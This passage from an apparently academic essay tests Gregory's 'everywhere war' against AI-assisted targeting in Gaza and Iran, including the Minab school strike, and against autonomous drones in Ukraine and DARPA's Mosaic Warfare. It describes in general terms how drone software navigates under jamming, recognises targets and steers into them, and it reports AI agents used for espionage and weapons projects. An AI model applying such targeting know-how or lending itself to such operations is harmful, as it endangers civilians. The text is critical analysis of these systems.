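As well as watching individuals, the army used a tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks on a map and coloured each one according to how many residents had left. It followed more than a million mobile phones, close to the number of active subscriptions in the territory. Officers told journalists that the map helped them decide what they could do in each area and which weapons to use. Human Rights Watch doubts that it was accurate enough for this, since Israel had cut the power lines and bombing had damaged the phone network. A block could look empty when it was full of people whose phones didn't work. The map is close to what Gregory had earlier called "the space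 of the target", which describes it better than his 2011 slogan, "everywhere war".

Gregory had already stopped treating the hunt for individuals as the main form of modern war. He had written about Palestine in *The Colonial Present* years before he wrote about drones. In *Borderization and bombs*, a 2019 post on his blog Geographical Imaginations, he insists that individuation is "only one modality of later modern war" and that bombing and siege still target whole populations. He also says he is no longer persuaded by Chamayou's claim that the battlefield has shrunk to the body of the target, a claim he had followed in *Moving targets*.

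Gregory's evidence comes from Afghanistan and Syria. In a Geographical Imaginations post about drones, he notes that conventional aircraft carried out 90 per cent of air strikes at crucial moments of the Afghan war, although drones often supplied the intelligence. He illustrates this with a drone image of the "Mother of All Bombs", a huge American bomb, exploding in Afghanistan in April 2017. In Syria, Russian and government forces also had drones, but mostly preferred saturation bombing and artillery to precision weapons.

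This later view fits Gaza, where Israel combined siege, mass bombing and the tracking of individuals. But it treats hunting individuals and attacking a population as different kinds of violence, and in Gaza the first seems to have contributed to the second. A list of 37,000 people, each with a home and a permitted number of bystander deaths, targets individuals, but an army that works through enough of it is bombing a population.

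### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to pick out points of interest but did not directly create targets.

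The Iran war was a war between states, and Gregory's concept explains less of it than it does of the drone strikes in Pakistan. The killing of Khamenei was the kind of manhunt he described, but it was part of a large conventional air campaign. His older work on how the US Air Force sped up the kill chain relates more closely to this war. Maven reportedly cut the time needed for one part of that process, drawing up proposed target lists, from hours to minutes.

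AI target selection did not win the war with Iran for the United States. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. Gregory had made a similar criticism of the Pentagon's hopes for "frictionless war", and the narrow strait is a good example of the friction he meant.

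### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but experts identified fragments at the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile.

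The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. American officials told the *New York Times* in March that a preliminary inquiry had traced the mistake to officers at Central Command, who created the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. By then the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

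AI's role is less certain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people. Semafor explained that AI mostly helped the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that had been on record for years. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role.

In October, people involved in the internal review gave Bloomberg an account that links Maven more closely to the mistake, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the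 site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

The two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong label in the records, the software passed it on, and other people accepted the result. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". On this evidence, AI contributed to the attack but did not introduce the error. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so no official investigation has publicly tied the strike to AI.

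Minab also differs from the drone strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, where people watched civilians for hours and misread what they saw. The problem at Minab was an old database entry. A recent satellite image might have exposed it, since the playground markings were visible from above.

### What does human approval protect?

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, and the Israeli military may also be right that its officers approve their targets. But approval protects civilians only if the person who gives it can discover a mistake. An Israeli officer with 20 seconds and no duty to examine the raw intelligence could hardly do so. The Americans had a better chance, because the evidence about the school was public and their own system reportedly warned them that the data were old.

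Feldstein thinks reviewers now have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, considers the moment of approval less important. In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often caused civilian deaths, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat such errors faster. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

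Lewis's remedy would not have saved the children at Minab, who died on the first day, but it might prevent another such strike if the people who use these systems learn what went wrong. Nearly nine months after the attack, the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Lewis also says militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

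## Autonomous drones and the front line in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets and people approved them, but in Ukraine some of the software runs on the weapon itself. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can navigate, recognise a target and steer into it without a pilot for at least part of the flight. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

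### What the software does

The most common drone at the front is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft loaded with explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. By June 2026 the two armies were launching thousands of drones a day, "still mostly flown by pilots", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

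A pilot needs a radio link to the drone, and both armies jam these links. The link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops towards the ground and hills or buildings block the signal. Developers have responded by giving software three tasks. It navigates when jammers block satellite positioning, for example by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. It picks out vehicles or people in the video. Once a pilot has chosen a target, the software can also track it and steer the drone into it after the link fails.

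*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this final step "last mile" autonomy and gives the example of a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, which advertises it as precise even when the target is moving. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, confirms that both countries have used all three functions in combat, but *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still describes the drones they have deployed as semi-autonomous.

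People still decide where to send a drone and what kind of target it should attack, and they usually pick the specific vehicle or soldier too. Wood and colleagues point out that certain anti-radar and anti-ship missiles have long selected individual targets on their own, within limits that people set in advance.

Armies can also get around jamming without AI. Since 2024 both sides have flown drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot block. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot, which matters to Ukraine because it is short of troops. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes Ukraine's front line as "increasingly held by machines". Autonomy appeals partly because one person could eventually send out many drones.

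Danylo Tsvok, who runs the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry founded in March 2026, wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command, which is still only a plan. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on one battlefield within a few years.

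### Strikes without a pilot

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces sent a drone to attack a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, but they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays the *New York Times* account, in which the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people sheltering nearby.

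In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that existing law cannot easily assign blame for these deaths, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander who did not foresee the deaths might escape prosecution. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants a treaty that places duties on states and makes the companies that build such weapons liable. The gap in the law may be real, but human responsibility is easier to trace here than the argument suggests, because someone chose a petrol station in a city and sent a weapon there that nobody could call back.

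Staples describes the attack as apparently the war's first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon choosing its own target, but a Ukrainian strike in 2024 is a stronger candidate. Ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, in what seems to have been a one-off test. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm. Wood and colleagues use that word for drones that coordinate with one another, and in February 2026 they still thought AI-enabled swarms "may not be far over the horizon".

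A Ukrainian campaign in June 2026 against supply routes between Russia and Crimea is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) reports that autonomous Hornet drones hit many targets there without human intervention. In the same month, Reuters reported that Ukraine kept a human in the loop on combat decisions. Both reports could be true if people chose the targets beforehand and the drones only had to find and hit them.

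The software in Zaporizhzhia searched for a type of object, not a person, so these weapons do not simply continue the individuation of war. The attack resembled a signature strike, but the pattern was the shape of a tank in a camera image, and nobody looked at the match before the drone attacked. Software trained to recognise soldiers would likewise treat any soldier as a target, whatever that person had done. This is closer to the old rules of the battlefield than to the Obama administration's use of "baseball cards" to select individual suspects.

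### Is there still a front line?

Ukraine seems to be a poor case for the everywhere war, because two states are fighting over territory along a front of about 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine alone has around a million people in its armed forces, and Livingstone calls the conflict the largest land war in Europe since 1945. Russia's government long refused to use the word "war", but the fighting counts as an armed conflict without any broadening of the legal definition of a battlefield.

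Drone crews in Ukraine also face a danger that crews in Nevada, flying remote-split operations over Afghanistan, did not. Many first-person-view drones fly no more than 10 or 20 kilometres, so their pilots work from cellars and dugouts near the front, where enemy drone crews hunt them. Gregory was describing powerful states that struck weaker places at little risk to themselves. In Ukraine both armies have drones, and the Ukrainians have used theirs to make up for a lack of soldiers against a larger invader.

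Drones have made the front in Ukraine deeper because they can hit soldiers and vehicles many kilometres behind the most forward positions. Both armies therefore spread their troops out, as earlier armies did under artillery fire. Bousquet's history of weapons explains this change better than Gregory's slogan of "everywhere war" does, and Mégret's legal argument explains little about it.

Operators can still use short-range drones to hunt individuals. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones in Kherson province. Operators watched people, including pedestrians, through the drones' cameras and dropped explosives on them. Gregory's work on drone video applies here, although these operators had no file on their victims and were only a few kilometres away.

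### The war behind the lines

The case for applying Gregory's "everywhere war" is stronger away from the front. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to attack several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The operators reportedly controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile phone network. A short-range drone can therefore strike almost anywhere if somebody drives it close enough.

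Civilian phones are part of the kill chain on the Ukrainian side as well. Since 2022 Ukrainians have been able to report Russian troop positions through a government chatbot called eVorog, and a separate app lets them report approaching missiles and drones. Such reporting blurs the distinction between soldier and civilian that Gregory examined in the borderlands. Lawyers disagree about whether people who send these reports lose their civilian protection under the laws of war.

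Private companies also supply Ukraine with technology. Ukrainian drone units rely on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, which Russian forces try to jam. Palantir has provided software. Its MetaConstellation product combines satellite images and radar data with sources such as social media posts. Clearview AI, which says it has collected two billion images of faces from Russian social media, has offered Ukraine its facial recognition system. Wood and colleagues think its likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. They caution that many descriptions of such products come from the companies' marketing.

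Software development has extended the war further. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, summarises a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators have handed whole espionage and weapons projects to AI agents. Poda writes from Kyiv that war has "seeped into places where it isn't formally called war", which is very close to Gregory's argument about cyberspace.

In an essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), Marijn Hoijtink, who also co-wrote the study of speed in Gaza, describes how officials and technology companies treat Ukraine as a laboratory. Ukraine encourages this by sharing battlefield data with allied countries through its Brave1 Dataroom so that they can train their own software. Hoijtink argues that if military innovation depends on experiments in real wars, war becomes "endless and everywhere".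 The essay uses Gregory's word without citing him. It identifies an incentive to keep testing weapons in wars, but this is not evidence that anyone has prolonged a war to do so.

Armed groups elsewhere use similar methods. In Myanmar, resistance fighters who took up arms after the 2021 coup have bombed the army with home-built and converted commercial drones, and the army has since acquired many drones of its own. Neither side needed the worldwide network of bases behind Shaw's "Predator Empire". Cheap parts were available in both countries, and some of Myanmar's rebels were experimenting with drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so not all of this can be credited to Ukraine.

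An army can now build its kill chain largely from civilian goods, including phones, commercial satellites and hobbyists' computers. This is a greater change than the reach of the attacks. Bombers were already destroying cities far behind the front in the Second World War, so long-range attacks alone do not make the war in Ukraine an everywhere war. Gregory anticipated the use of civilian goods better in his writing on cyberspace than in his work on Predator drones.

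### Mosaic warfare

Some research on military AI uses the phrase "everywhere war" without naming Gregory. The sociologist Lucy Suchman, whose criticism of autonomous weapons Downey draws on, co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of how the Pentagon funds academic research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents inviting research proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. They write that "critical scholars" gave the name "everywhere war" to American strategy after 2001, citing Chamayou and the anthropologist Joseph Masco. Gregory does not appear in their bibliography.

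The study connects the phrase with "Mosaic Warfare", a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In February 2019 DARPA asked researchers for ways to spread the steps of the kill chain across many crewed and uncrewed machines. One machine might find a target, another track it and a third attack it. Commanders could then recombine the machines for the next task, like tiles in a mosaic. In October 2021 DARPA issued a further call for this to happen "at mission speed".

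Widder and colleagues argue that counterterrorism and preparation for war with China have both moved American planning away from "the front" and towards operations "on the edge". This shift is only loosely linked to Gregory's "everywhere war". DARPA justified the mosaic by citing "peer competitors", meaning states about as strong as the United States, whereas Gregory wrote mostly about borderlands where no such rival existed. A dispersed force can also fight entirely inside one recognised war zone. Finally, a call for proposals is evidence of what officials wanted, but the military may have received something different.

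Ukraine has assembled something similar from cheaper parts. One drone finds a target and another hits it, and a commercial satellite often connects the crews. Tsvok's ambition to join weapons and data into "one single living organism" sounds much like DARPA's. *Investigating the kill cloud* (Bhila, 2025) reports on a Berlin conference where whistleblowers, artists and researchers discussed such networks. Bhila argues that a "kill cloud" has replaced the kill chain, and stresses its colonial overtones and the violence it allows against distant populations. Bhila's emphasis is closer to Gregory's concerns than DARPA's plans for a war between equals are.

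The funding documents have a firmer connection to Gregory's work on patterns of life. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera that would learn what was ordinary in a scene and send an alert when something was not. Widder and colleagues also found that officials repeatedly praised a technique, admitted it had a problem, and treated the problem as a reason to fund more research. A 2018 funding call cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Within a few years, similar calls presented AI as inevitable.

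### Digital enemies and myths about AI

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that Western militaries increasingly fight "a one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". Sensors record what people do, and analysts convert the records into targets. Sensors cannot measure an enemy's reasons for fighting, so the representation leaves them out. An army may then become more efficient at destroying targets without coming closer to victory. Precision weapons made up 8 per cent of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003, but the Taliban still retook Afghanistan in 2021.

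This is close to what Gregory called the space of the target, although Barrett-Taylor and Wilde do not use his terms. They give targeting only an "adjunct role" in Ukraine and suspect it is partly for show. That underrates small drones, which accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment, according to a February 2025 estimate by researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's wider argument has held up better, since the destruction had not ended the war by November 2026.

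In a *Geopolitics* forum, *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, Eslami, Vieira and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that the rivalry behind these weapons is a single AI arms race. They describe overlapping competitions in fields such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. The geography they describe consists of supply chains, alliances and centres of innovation, which Gregory mostly leaves out of his account of three borderlands. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia shows why supply chains matter, because it depended on a computer from an American company.

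Csernatoni and colleagues warn that treating AI as an unstoppable force makes military AI seem inevitable and strengthens the companies that sell it. Some of their scepticism about the technology is now out of date, since software has selected targets and killed people without a pilot. Their political warning still applies. Jon Lindsay writes in the same collection that even fully automated drones depend on people to specify the targets and decide to use the weapon.

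Csernatoni's essay borrows from Shaw's later work on robots, the most direct link between the everywhere war and autonomous weapons. In "Robot Wars" (2017), Shaw predicted that autonomous machines would create new sites of violence as they moved and reacted, so no commander would need to mark out a battlefield beforehand. The Bakhmut test only partly fits that prediction, because people first chose the area where the drones would kill. Shaw was also imagining a future American empire of robots, whereas the drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia belonged to two neighbouring countries fighting over land.
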